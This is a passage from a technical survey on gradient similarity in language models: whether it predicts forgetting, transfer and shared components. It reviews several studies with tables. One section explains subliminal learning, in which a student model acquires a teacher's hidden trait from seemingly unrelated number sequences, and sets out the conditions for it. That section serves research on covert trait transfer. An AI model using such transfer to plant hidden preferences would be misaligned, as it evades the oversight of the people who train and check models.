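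The rule uses only the sign of the cosine and recomputes the cosine at every step. But someone predicting the outcome of fine-tuning has to rely on a single cosine, measured at the pretrained weights, for a run of hundreds or thousands of steps.

A very high cosine similarity isn't clearly the best case. Du and colleagues note that if the auxiliary and main tasks' gradients align perfectly, adding the auxiliary gradient has the same effect as raising the learning rate. They think an auxiliary task helps mostly through the part of its gradient that doesn't align, because that part can teach the network features that the main task needs later.

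### Forgetting that hardly depends on the task

The clearest negative result comes from Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned 85 separate copies of OLMo-1B, a small language model whose pretraining data is public. Each copy was trained on a different instruction-following task for 1,000 steps of eight examples. For every copy, they measured how much the loss had risen on about 140,000 pretraining texts of up to 2,048 tokens. This produced a table of about 12 million measurements, with a row for each task and a column for each text.

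None of the four kinds of similarity they tried came close to predicting the numbers in the table.

| Similarity between task and text | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 |
| Internal representations | 0.021 |
| Dot product of the text's gradient and the total change in weights | −0.003 |
| Dot product of the two gradients, with the sign reversed | 0.061 |

Jin and Ren reversed the sign of the last measure so that higher values indicate more gradient conflict, which should go with more forgetting. The correlation of 0.061 therefore has the sign the Taylor expansion predicts, but it accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation.

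The forgetting followed a pattern. In the simplest model that Jin and Ren fitted, each task and each text gets one number, and the predicted forgetting is the product of the two. Suppose two tasks have the numbers 1 and 2, and two texts have 0.01 and 0.03. The predicted increases in loss on the two texts are 0.01 and 0.03 after learning the first task, and 0.02 and 0.06 after learning the second. The increase is three times as large for the second text as for the first, whichever task the language model learns. A table of these predictions, with a row for each task and a column for each text, has rank 1. A rank-3 table is the sum of three such tables, so it can also represent texts whose loss rises especially after certain tasks.

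The rank-1 model explained more than half of the variation in forgetting (R² above 0.5), and the rank-3 model explained about 69%. If the measurements had been pure noise, a rank-3 model of 85 rows would have explained only about 4%. So one can account for most of the variation by knowing how easily the model forgets each text and how much each task disturbs the model overall, without knowing how the text and task are related.

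Predictions for new tasks support the same conclusion. Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 examples after fine-tuning on a new task, then predicted it for the rest. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, they predicted which examples the model would stop answering correctly and scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall. Random guessing scored 6.4. A predictor that adds an effect for the task to an effect for the example scored 55.8, and also accounting for interactions between particular tasks and examples raised this only to 58.2. These interactions mattered more in MPT-7B, where including them cut the typical error by about a fifth.

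Where the fine-tuning task did affect forgetting, the pattern was hard to explain. OLMo-7B forgot Stack Overflow pages less after fine-tuning on summarisation and more after fine-tuning on certain paraphrasing tasks.

A low-rank table can be consistent with the gradient account. If all 85 tasks moved the weights in nearly the same direction, for example away from web text and towards short answers, the first-order formula would also produce a table of rank 1. But then the gradient dot products should have predicted the forgetting fairly well. The loss on some texts may instead curve steeply in many directions, so that almost any movement of the weights raises it. Both explanations are inferences, since Jin and Ren offer no theory of why the rank is low.

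Jin and Ren also tested the score as a way of reducing forgetting. They compared ways of choosing texts for replay, in which developers mix some old texts into fine-tuning. Favouring texts that the model had forgotten in an earlier run worked better than choosing at random, and so did favouring texts that the low-rank model predicted it would forget. Choosing by gradient dot product gave no improvement. This result is hard to interpret because they describe sampling texts in proportion to the dot product. Taken literally, that favours texts whose gradients align with the task, which the model should be least likely to forget.

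### Forgetting where gradients conflict

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger relationship in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They tested five language models, with one to seven billion weights each, on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They then trained each model on the questions it got wrong and checked whether it still answered the others correctly.

For each question that a model had answered correctly, they computed the dot product of the question's gradient and the gradient of the new training data. They kept the questions with negative scores and compared the third with the most negative scores to the third with the least negative. The table shows the share of questions forgotten in each group for MMLU and for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

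| Model | MMLU, weakest conflict | MMLU, strongest conflict | MedQA, weakest conflict | MedQA, strongest conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.4% | 48.9% | 20.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 37.9% | 0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 36.0% | 1.2% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 58.6% | 0% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 12.6% |

The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. The clear exception was Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA. Judging by the total number of questions it forgot, the model forgot about 15% of the questions in the middle third, slightly more than in the third with the strongest conflict.

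The size of the score separated the MMLU questions that Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot from those it kept, but the sign alone was almost useless. The group sizes imply that about 96% of the questions the model had answered correctly had negative scores, yet it forgot only 21% of them.

The size of the dot product may partly reflect how unsure the model was. In a multiple-choice question, the gradient is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the right answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, the gradient is about nine times as long as if it gives it 0.95, other things being equal. Because the dot product grows with the gradient's length, the group with the strongest conflict may contain many questions that the model only just got right, and almost any training could make it get those wrong.

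*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives an example of how a small change in output scores can make a model forget a correct answer. Jin and Ren corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods, and the model then wrongly classified two questions about losing weight as "not duplicates". Before the correction, the model's score for the token "duplicates" was 0.07 higher than its score for "not". The update lowered the score for "duplicates" by 0.40 and the score for "not" by 0.26, which put "not" ahead by 0.07.

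Yang and colleagues also tested more directly whether conflict causes forgetting. The dot product is a sum over weights, so they could freeze every weight that made a negative contribution and train the rest. They used half of the correctly answered questions to decide which weights to freeze and measured forgetting on the other half. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, forgetting fell from 26.0% to 10.9% on MMLU and from 50.4% to 11.6% on MedQA, and the model learned at least as many new questions as with ordinary fine-tuning.

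This is better evidence than the comparison of thirds because it comes from changing the conflict and observing the effect. However, the frozen weights made up roughly half of the model, and freezing that many might protect old answers no matter which weights were chosen. Freezing a random selection of the same size would have tested whether the choice mattered.

### Why the two results differ

Comparing only the extreme groups exaggerates a relationship, but that doesn't explain the gap between these studies. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, the totals imply that the model forgot 1% of the questions in the first third, at most 17% in the middle third, and 49% in the last. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between a question's group and whether the model forgot it, compared with 0.061 in OLMo-1B.

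The number of training steps doesn't explain it either, since both studies used long runs, but the distance the weights moved might. Yang and colleagues' comparison of thirds comes from runs that used plain gradient descent with very small learning rates. Trained this way, Qwen2.5 1.5B had learned only a quarter of the MMLU questions in its training data after 25 passes, compared with 95% when trained with the Adam optimizer. The weights in the plain gradient descent runs may have stayed close enough to their starting point for a first-order prediction to work.

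In OLMo-1B, replacing the task gradient with the total change in weights made the prediction slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.003. The replacement should have helped if the score failed because later steps went in a different direction from the first. This suggests that the cause was curvature or errors in the measurement itself. Jin and Ren compressed their vectors by random projection, which could hide a weak relationship but is unlikely to reduce a strong one to almost nothing.

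Whether a model learns single facts or whole tasks might also matter, but these two studies don't isolate that difference. Yang and colleagues trained each model on hundreds of questions at once. In the FLAN-T5 study, models learned one correction at a time, and learning one answer still damaged an apparently unrelated one.

The question-answering and OLMo-1B experiments clearly differ in how the old data relate to the new. In the question-answering experiments, the old and new data came from the same benchmark, had the same layout and called for a one-letter answer. For OLMo-1B, the old data were web pages and other documents, and the loss was an average over as many as 2,048 tokens. Gradients from such different kinds of text may be too weakly related for the first-order term to matter much.

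The two studies also measure forgetting differently. One counts lost answers, which depend on how close the model was to choosing another answer, while the other measures the rise in average loss, which does not depend on this. The OLMo-1B correlation pools 85 tasks whose gradients probably differ in magnitude for reasons unrelated to forgetting, such as answer length.

The dot product seems to predict forgetting when the data are closely matched and the changes are small, partly because it picks out answers that were already fragile. This is an inference from two very different experiments. To test it, one could fine-tune a single model, measure forgetting on both kinds of old data, and check whether the dot product predicts it better than the length of the old gradient alone.

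### Raising the similarity on purpose

Gradient similarity and transfer could be correlated because they share a common cause. For instance, easy tasks might both align with pretraining data and improve quickly. An intervention avoids this problem by changing the similarity while keeping the data and model size fixed. Chen and colleagues attempted this during pretraining with their Nexus method.

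Nexus takes several small steps on a temporary copy of the model, each on a different batch of data, which will usually come from a different source. It then passes the total displacement to an ordinary optimizer as if it were a gradient. With two batches and a step size γ, the gradient of the second batch after the first step is approximately g₂ − γH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of its loss. Averaging over the two possible orders of the batches gives a total displacement, measured from the end of the steps back to the start, of

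γ(g₁ + g₂) − ½γ² ∇(g₁ · g₂)

The optimizer lowers this quantity, which reduces both losses and raises the dot product of the gradients. Chen and colleagues scale each gradient to length 1 first, so their method raises the cosine instead. The number of forward and backward passes is the same as in ordinary training.

The table shows how Nexus compared with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, on a model with three billion weights as γ increased.

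| Training method | Pretraining loss | Cosine within pretraining data | Cosine with data from another distribution | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 0.450 | 0.223 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.01 | 1.598 | 0.454 | 0.225 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.04 | 1.600 | 0.542 | 0.288 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.10 | 1.602 | 0.547 | 0.304 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.40 | 1.622 | 0.566 | 0.351 | 37.7% |

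Up to γ = 0.10, similarity and accuracy rose together while the pretraining loss stayed nearly constant. At 0.40, similarity was highest, but the pretraining loss was worse and most of the accuracy gain disappeared. Higher similarity is therefore not enough to preserve the accuracy gain if raising it also worsens the pretraining loss.

In the main comparison, at γ = 0.10, accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32% to 40% on harder mathematics, and from 43% to 47% on a programming test. It fell from 32.8% to 29.6% on a set of difficult science questions. Results on single benchmarks are not very stable. When Chen and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule, accuracy on GSM8K fell by one point instead of rising, although average accuracy still rose from 41.0% to 43.4%. The average loss on the benchmarks was steadier, falling by about 0.03 under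 both schedules.

The experiment shows that the training procedure caused the improvement, because the data, architecture and pretraining loss were the same or nearly so. It is weaker evidence that gradient similarity was the reason, because an inner loop changes more about training than one cosine, and some of the measurements don't fit that explanation well. On GSM8K, which had the largest gain in accuracy, the cosine between the task and the pretraining data fell from 0.037 to 0.033. In their analysis of the main run, Chen and colleagues also report that similarity within the pretraining data rose only from 0.450 to 0.466, much less than in the sweep at the same γ.

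To test whether normalised gradients alone explained the advantage of Nexus, Chen and colleagues fed them directly to Adam without the inner loop, and the advantage disappeared. With the Muon optimizer, however, Nexus slowed training and did worse on downstream tasks than it did with AdamW. The benefit of raising similarity may therefore depend on the optimizer.

Nexus concerns the average similarity over a whole pretraining run, and it produces models that do better on new tasks. It doesn't test whether a particular cosine similarity, measured just before fine-tuning, predicts which old texts the model will forget.

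### Do the two tasks need to share inputs?

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) suggest why results like these are so inconsistent. They argue that the cosine between two tasks' gradients is informative only if researchers measure both tasks on the same inputs. If they are right, comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data this way can't work, because the two normally share no texts.

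Each of their tasks is to predict a property of a molecule, such as whether it is toxic or has a certain side effect. For each pair of tasks, they compared the gradient cosine with the correlation between the tasks' labels. They defined overlap as the number of molecules measured for both tasks divided by the number measured for either. They then reduced the overlap by giving different tasks different random subsets of the molecules.

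| Overlap | Correlation between gradient cosines and label correlations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

Zhang and Cheng fitted a curve to these figures and put the threshold at 29.7%. They say the data come from SIDER, a database of drug side effects with 351 pairs of tasks, but their table lists only 66 pairs. In a separate dataset on how strongly compounds inhibit 21 enzymes, the correlation was 0.67 at an average overlap of only about 20%. They attribute this to the pairs with above-average overlap.

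They also present a proof that the cosine between tasks' gradients carries no information about how the tasks are related when they share no inputs. They argue that gradients on separate samples are independent once the weights are fixed, so any agreement between them must come from differences in the kinds of molecules.

Gradient similarity can fully reveal how two tasks are related even when they share no inputs. Let a model with a single weight θ predict θx, and let tasks A and B have no inputs in common. The labels in task A equal x, and those in task B either all equal x or all equal −x. With the loss ½(θx − y)², the gradient at θ = 0 is −xy. On every nonzero input, this gradient is negative for task A. For task B, it is negative if the labels equal x and positive if they equal −x. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients is therefore 1 when the tasks are the same and −1 when they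 are opposites.

Gradients from two tasks can be related even when the molecules for each task are chosen separately. Separate selection makes the sampling noise independent, but each gradient also depends on the rule that connects inputs to labels, and the cosine between the gradients can still show whether the two rules agree.

The measured threshold has a different weakness. Zhang and Cheng use the correlation between labels as ground truth, but they can compute it only for molecules that both tasks share. This correlation becomes less reliable as the overlap shrinks, and at 10% overlap they had to drop 14 of the 66 task pairs because too few shared molecules remained. They attribute half of the decline to this instability but say they can't fully separate it from a failure of the gradients. To check for circularity, they built artificial tasks with a known relationship, and the cosines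 correlated with it at 0.63.

Label correlation is also a limited measure of transfer, because two tasks can have uncorrelated labels and still benefit from the same features. Zhang and Cheng's comparison of the cosine with the benefit of joint training is more relevant. Across 66 pairs of toxicity tasks, all measured on the same molecules, the cosine had a correlation of 0.71 with the accuracy gained by training on both tasks.

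Label correlation is undefined when a language model's task and a pretraining text have no inputs in common, but the Taylor expansion still applies because it holds for any two losses that depend on the same weights. In the question-answering experiments, the old and new questions never overlapped, because the models had answered one set correctly and the other wrongly. The score still separated the questions that the models forgot from those they kept. Du and colleagues also state that the inputs of their two tasks don't have to match. Zhang and Cheng note that their threshold would need separate testing on language tasks, which may share no data.

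Their concern does apply to interpreting a high cosine. When the inputs differ, the cosine reflects the similarity of both the inputs and the work the model must do on them. This isn't a problem for predicting a change in loss, which depends on both. But a high cosine doesn't establish that two tasks require the same work from the model, because a shared layout or vocabulary could produce the same score.

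Predictions can also be poor when tasks share all their inputs. In *"It's a Match!" A Benchmark of Task Affinity Scores for Joint Learning*, Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of predicting which tasks benefit from joint training. Their five computer-vision tasks, which included finding edges, estimating depth and estimating surface normals (the directions surfaces face), all used the same photographs of indoor scenes. They trained a network for each task and for each pair, and measured how much training with a partner task reduced a task's loss on new images.

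Over all the pairs, gradient cosine had a correlation of −0.08 with the gain from joint training. It was somewhat better at ranking possible partners for a single task, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, but it identified the best partner for only one of the five tasks. The most successful method was to give a network the correct labels of one task as extra input for another and measure how much they helped. This found the best partner for four tasks, though its correlation with the gains was only 0.47. Five tasks from one dataset are a small sample, and the correlation for gradient cosine ranged from −0.37 to 0.79 across individual tasks.

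Depth and surface normals had by far the highest gradient cosine, at 0.084, yet each did at least slightly worse when trained with the other. Edge detection gained 78% from training with surface normals, although their cosine was only 0.006. Surface normals gained about 2% from training with edge detection. Gradient cosine is symmetric, so it cannot predict this difference.

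## Can gradients align when the two tasks use different components?

Yes, because the cosine for a whole model combines the agreement in every part of the network, so two gradients can have a high cosine even if they agree only in the output layer. Conversely, two tasks can depend on the same attention head without having aligned gradients, because a head that already works well needs little correction.

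### Splitting the cosine over components

The dot product of two gradients is a sum over weights, so we can group the weights into components and compute a separate dot product for each. Let s be a component's share of the squared length of the fine-tuning gradient, and t its share of the squared length of the pretraining gradient. The whole-model cosine is then

sum over components of √(s × t) × (cosine within the component)

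A component has a large weight only if it has a large share of both gradients. In the example below, each block has the same share of both, so its weight, √(s × t), equals that share. The output layer converts the model's final internal state into a score for every possible token.

| Block | Share of squared length | Cosine within the block | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 81% | 0.9 | 0.73 |
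| Attention heads | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| MLP layers | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.73, and none of it comes from the heads or the MLPs. If the heads had a cosine of 1 and the other two blocks had cosines of zero, the total would be only 0.09. Changing the MLPs' cosine from zero to −0.9 in that case would bring the total to zero.

A block's cosine can hide disagreement in the same way. A cosine of zero across all the attention heads might mean that no head is aligned, or that one head is aligned and another conflicts. A finer split helps to distinguish these cases. *Select or Project?* divides its model into 113 weight matrices: the word embeddings and seven matrices in each of 16 layers. Each attention head uses slices of four of the seven matrices in its layer, so the matrices can be split further to compare single heads.

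The shares also depend on the optimizer. Suppose Adam makes the fine-tuning step about equally large for every weight, and the output layer, heads and MLPs contain 10%, 30% and 60% of the weights. Their shares of the step's squared length would then be about the same percentages. If nothing else changed, the output layer would count for √(0.10 × 0.81) ≈ 0.28 instead of 0.81, and the total would fall from 0.73 to 0.26.

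Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, give some evidence that the optimizer matters this much in practice. They estimated the value of each training example by retraining a model on random subsets of the data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058.

### What alignment in one layer requires

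A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix. During training, backpropagation computes the layer's error signal δ, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single token, the derivative for each weight is one entry of a times one entry of δ, a fact EK-FAC relies on. The layer's gradient is therefore the outer product of δ and a, the matrix of all these products.

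Multiplying two such tables entry by entry and adding the results gives

dot product of the gradients = (a_F · a_P) × (δ_F · δ_P)

where F stands for the fine-tuning token and P for the pretraining token. Suppose the inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the error signals are (1, −1) and (1, 0). The inputs have a dot product of 4 and the errors a dot product of 1, so the gradients have a dot product of 4. The lengths factor in the same way, so the cosine between the gradients is the cosine between the inputs times the cosine between the errors.

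*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this identity to compute the dot products between all the examples in a batch with one backward pass, without ever building the gradients. It also extends the identity to text. The gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, so the dot product becomes a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each text:

dot product = sum over all pairs (t, u) of (a_t · a_u) × (δ_t · δ_u)

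Two texts of 2,048 tokens form about 4.2 million pairs in each layer, with one token from each text. A pair contributes to the gradient similarity only if the two tokens' inputs are related to each other and their errors are too.

Two texts can contain the same inputs and the same errors and still have unrelated gradients. Suppose x and y are perpendicular inputs, and u and v are perpendicular errors. In one text, x comes with u and y with v, while in the other the errors are swapped. All four pairs of tokens across the two texts contribute zero to the gradient similarity, because either their inputs or their errors are perpendicular. Gradients in a layer align only if similar inputs in the two texts come with similar errors.

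### When sharing and alignment come apart

The identity separates several situations that a single cosine can confuse.

| Situation | Inputs to the component | Error signals | Effect on the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component, same correction | similar | similar | positive |
| Shared component, opposite corrections | similar | opposite | negative |
| Shared component that already works | similar | close to zero | little or none |
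| Different components | may differ | may differ | can be positive through format, word frequency or the output layer |

If the head that copies names from a letter into a form copies too weakly both in forms and in web text, training on either task would strengthen the copying. If one of the head's matrices has an input cosine of 0.8 and an error cosine of 0.9, its gradient cosine is their product, 0.72. People who interpret alignment as reuse usually have this situation in mind.

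If a developer instead fine-tunes the model to replace every name with "[redacted]", the task involves the same head but calls for less copying. The error cosine might then be −0.9, which gives a gradient cosine of −0.72. A negative gradient cosine within a component can therefore be a sign that both tasks use it.

Output-layer gradients can point in opposite directions even when the model has processed two texts identically up to that layer. Suppose the model's final internal state h is the same in both texts, and it gives M possible next tokens equal probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives that if the texts continue with different tokens, the output-layer gradients have a dot product of −|h|²/M. If they continue with the same token, the dot product is |h|² × (M − 1)/M. When M = 2, the cosine is therefore −1 for different tokens and 1 for the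 same token.

A component that already works is harder to detect from gradients. *LESSER* gives the error signal at the output layer as the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This error has a length of about 0.01 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and is roughly a hundred times as long if the probability is 1/32. Every earlier layer receives its error through the output layer, so a confident, correct prediction usually produces very little error in those layers.

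Most tokens in ordinary text seem to be of this kind. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss on about ten million tokens for language models of several sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. The average loss came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024. A text's gradient therefore probably depends much more on its few badly predicted tokens than on the many well-predicted ones.

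If the model already copies names into forms with a probability of 0.99 but gets the punctuation wrong, the fine-tuning gradient comes mostly from the punctuation errors. Disabling the copying head would still ruin both the forms and the repeated names in web text. The two tasks can therefore use the same head without their gradients aligning, and this is most likely for the components that pretraining trained best. Averaging gradients over many texts helps reveal the shared head only to the extent that copying sometimes fails.

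Word frequency can align the gradients even when the two tasks use different heads and MLPs. Suppose the final internal states in two texts all share a large part m. The output-layer gradient for each text is then roughly the average error times m, where the average error is the predicted frequency of each token minus its actual frequency. A bus timetable and a price list both contain many digits. If the model underpredicts digits in both, the two gradients align in the output layer, even if the model uses different heads to predict times and prices.

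### Alignment from answer format

To separate the format of an answer from the task, Kim and colleagues rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats each, which gave 35 datasets. The formats fell into three classes: two-way judgements such as true or false, a choice of four labelled options, and structured output in JSON. They took 64 examples from each dataset and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, leaving out the word embeddings and the output layer.

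Single-example gradients are noisy, which lowers every cosine. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average cosine between two datasets by √(c_A × c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if c_A and c_B are both 0.1, an average cosine of 0.04 becomes 0.4.

Gradients from different benchmarks in the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same questions in different classes of format had a cosine close to zero. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints onwards. Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool.

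They conclude that influence measured by gradients does not imply that tasks are related. Their evidence supports this convincingly for cosine similarity, but it doesn't establish that the same question in two formats uses different components. A head or MLP layer that finds the answer might receive almost no gradient because it already works well in both formats, while the parts that produce "B" or "false" still need correcting. The alignment within a format might also come from a shared component, such as one that links an option to its label. This alignment was not confined to the output layer, because Kim and colleagues excluded that layer's weights.

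### The best case for the component reading

The case for reading alignment as shared components is much stronger when the cosine comes from the weights of a single head. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 or −0.016, so the product of two such cosines is only about 0.0002. A substantial cosine within one head therefore means that the head receives related inputs for the two tasks and that the later layers call for related changes in its output. (Opposite inputs with opposite errors would also give a positive cosine, but that is still a systematic relationship.)

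*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) supports this view by describing a gradient as a list of activations, each multiplied by how much the neuron that uses it could affect the network's output. If two gradients are similar, then similar activations could affect the output in similar ways. Michaud and colleagues rely on a related idea when they group predictions by their gradients and treat each group as a skill.

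The input factor is weaker evidence than the error factor. If all the inputs to a layer share a large part, the input cosine is high for almost any two texts. Evidence that the tasks are related then has to come from the error cosine, which depends on every later layer as well as on the head.

Even a high cosine within one head doesn't show that the model uses the head for either task. A gradient measures how the loss would change if the weights changed, so a component that currently does nothing can have a large gradient. Suppose a branch of the network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, and adds the result to the output. With u = 1 and v = 0, the branch adds nothing, so removing it has no effect. But the derivative of the loss with respect to v is the output error times u × x, which is nonzero whenever the error and x are nonzero. Two tasks that both require a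 larger output when x is positive would have gradients with respect to v whose cosine is 1.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a component can have a nonzero gradient even when it contributes nothing to the model's output. With LoRA's usual starting values, the added matrices have no effect on the output, yet some of them have nonzero gradients at the first step. The gradients show where training could change the model, and that change might be a new use for a part that the pretrained model hardly used. To establish that the model already used the part, researchers need to disable it.

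### Alignment between unrelated data

Subliminal learning shows that gradients can align even when the data have no meaning in common. In the best-known example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers also starts to prefer owls.

Alex Cloud and colleagues proved in 2025 that a student's first small step has this tendency if the student and the teacher start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen give the core of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). Suppose learning the trait moved the teacher's weights by Δ, and let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on the unrelated data with respect to its weights.

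1. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the unrelated data differ from the student's by about JΔ.
2. The student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference. With step size η, it moves by η JᵀJΔ.
3. The dot product of the student's movement with the teacher's is η Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = η |JΔ|². This is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, Δ points directly against the gradient of the trait's loss. The gradients of the matching task and the trait then align whenever learning the trait changed the teacher's outputs on the unrelated data at all. To first order, matching those outputs lowers the student's loss on the trait.

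For example, suppose the teacher moved by (0.1, 0.2) and the output on the unrelated data is θ₁ − 2θ₂, so that J = (1, −2). The teacher's output changed by −0.3, so the student moves in the direction (−0.3, 0.6). Its first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two movements is −0.03 + 0.12 = 0.09, which is positive. If the teacher had moved by (0.2, 0.1) instead, its output would not have changed and the student would not have moved.

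The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student with different initial weights has different derivatives, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, so there is no reason to expect its step to point along Δ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues similarly that the two models must share the structures that turn a preference into a shift in the numbers.

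*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the condition on a small network with one hidden layer. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, while its extra outputs, which have no defined meaning, received no training. The student learned only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise. The table shows how well the student then recognised digits.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
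|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, only the extra output weights trained | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

The digit outputs and the extra outputs have separate weights in the final layer, so that layer contributes zero to the dot product. All the alignment comes from the hidden layer, which both kinds of output use. The experiment therefore shows that gradients can align without shared meaning, but not that they can align without shared components. The theorem doesn't show this either, because |JΔ|² adds up effects from all the weights.

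Zhang and Chen studied a case where the tasks can use different weights. They trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained a student from the same checkpoint only to match the teacher's digit outputs. Almost none of the confusion carried over to the student in small convolutional networks. About 41% carried over in a fully connected network with four hidden neurons, and less did in wider ones. The theorem still holds in these networks, but it guarantees little if the trait mostly changes weights that don't affect the digit outputs.

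The proof covers only one step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied training over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They repeated a version of the digit experiment 100 times and measured the cosine between the student's gradient and the digit-recognition gradient at every step. The cosine was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. The students still reached an average accuracy of 55%.

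Whenever the two gradients aligned, Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of the student's gradient that pointed along the digit-recognition gradient. Accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. They left steps unchanged when the gradients conflicted, so the intervention removed the help but also pushed somewhat against digit recognition. The result is still good evidence that a tiny alignment can matter if it persists. A cosine of 0.0075 would fall within the normal spread that Kim and colleagues measured for unrelated datasets, though in a very different setting.

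The theorem usually doesn't cover language models, because the teacher in these experiments is often the original model with an instruction such as "You love cats." in its prompt. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so Δ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they replaced the student's activation along that direction with the original model's, the student lost more than half of its new preference.

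They also found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer the preference. A small fraction of the LoRA weights had very large gradients, which dominated each step and masked the weak but consistent signal. Adam rescales the update for each weight, which allowed the signal to affect training.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that it was typically absent when they fine-tuned all the weights but could be strong with low-rank methods such as LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which adds a vector to the teacher's activations, reports transfer without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer.

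### Controls

Several controls can rule out some of the less interesting explanations for a high cosine.

Subtracting the mean gradient removes what all the examples have in common. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after we subtract their mean, (10, 0), the cosine is −1. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean when choosing training data for mathematical reasoning. They also removed the 50 directions in which the gradients varied most, which held 87 to 89% of the remaining variance. Using only those 50 directions, they could tell which of five tests a set of target examples came from 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With the mean and the 50 directions removed, they could do so 71% of the time.

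The tests of LESSER also use centred gradients to compare batches of selected data. LESSER's selections had a cosine of 0.29 with LESS's selections, while random selections had a cosine of about zero with them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead subtracts the mean of each column from a table of cosines between 800 examples. This is equivalent to subtracting the average normalised gradient from one of the two normalised gradients in each comparison.

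The average pretraining gradient is already small, so subtracting it would probably change little when comparing a task with a pretraining corpus. Subtracting the average gradient of many different fine-tuning tasks from the task's gradient seems more useful, because it leaves what is specific to the task. Either way, the centred score no longer predicts the change in loss. Removing the main directions of variation, like correcting for curvature, may also discount a component that almost every text uses.

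Leaving out the output layer prevents it from dominating the total, as in the example with three blocks. Kim and colleagues did this, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* used only the final attention projection. (According to *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), cancellation, the earlier argument against using the last layers, is an unreliable guide.) Leaving out the output layer is only a partial control, because the error signals in every earlier layer still pass through the output weights. Two texts that require the same next token can therefore send similar errors into the rest of the network. Comparing formats that use different labels, such as A to D and 1 to 4, helps check for this.

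The most direct way to control for surface form is to match the format and length of the texts. One can adapt Kim and colleagues' design by writing the same task in several formats and checking whether the same pretraining texts score highly each time. Equal-length windows already control for length in the pretraining data.

Shuffling the labels keeps the questions, the format and the frequency of each answer but removes the link between questions and answers. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) did this with RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients from real and shuffled labels had a cosine similarity of about 1. After 400 steps, when the model had learned to answer "True" or "False" almost every time, the cosine similarity was around 0.2.

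This is a serious problem for a score measured at the end of pretraining, when the task gradient may reflect little besides the task's format. One remedy is to train briefly on the shuffled data first and then compute the gradient with the correct labels. Another is to subtract the shuffled-label gradient from the correct-label gradient before comparing it with the gradients of pretraining texts. Neither method can detect a shared component that already works, because its gradient is small.

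## What is found when gradients are traced to particular components?

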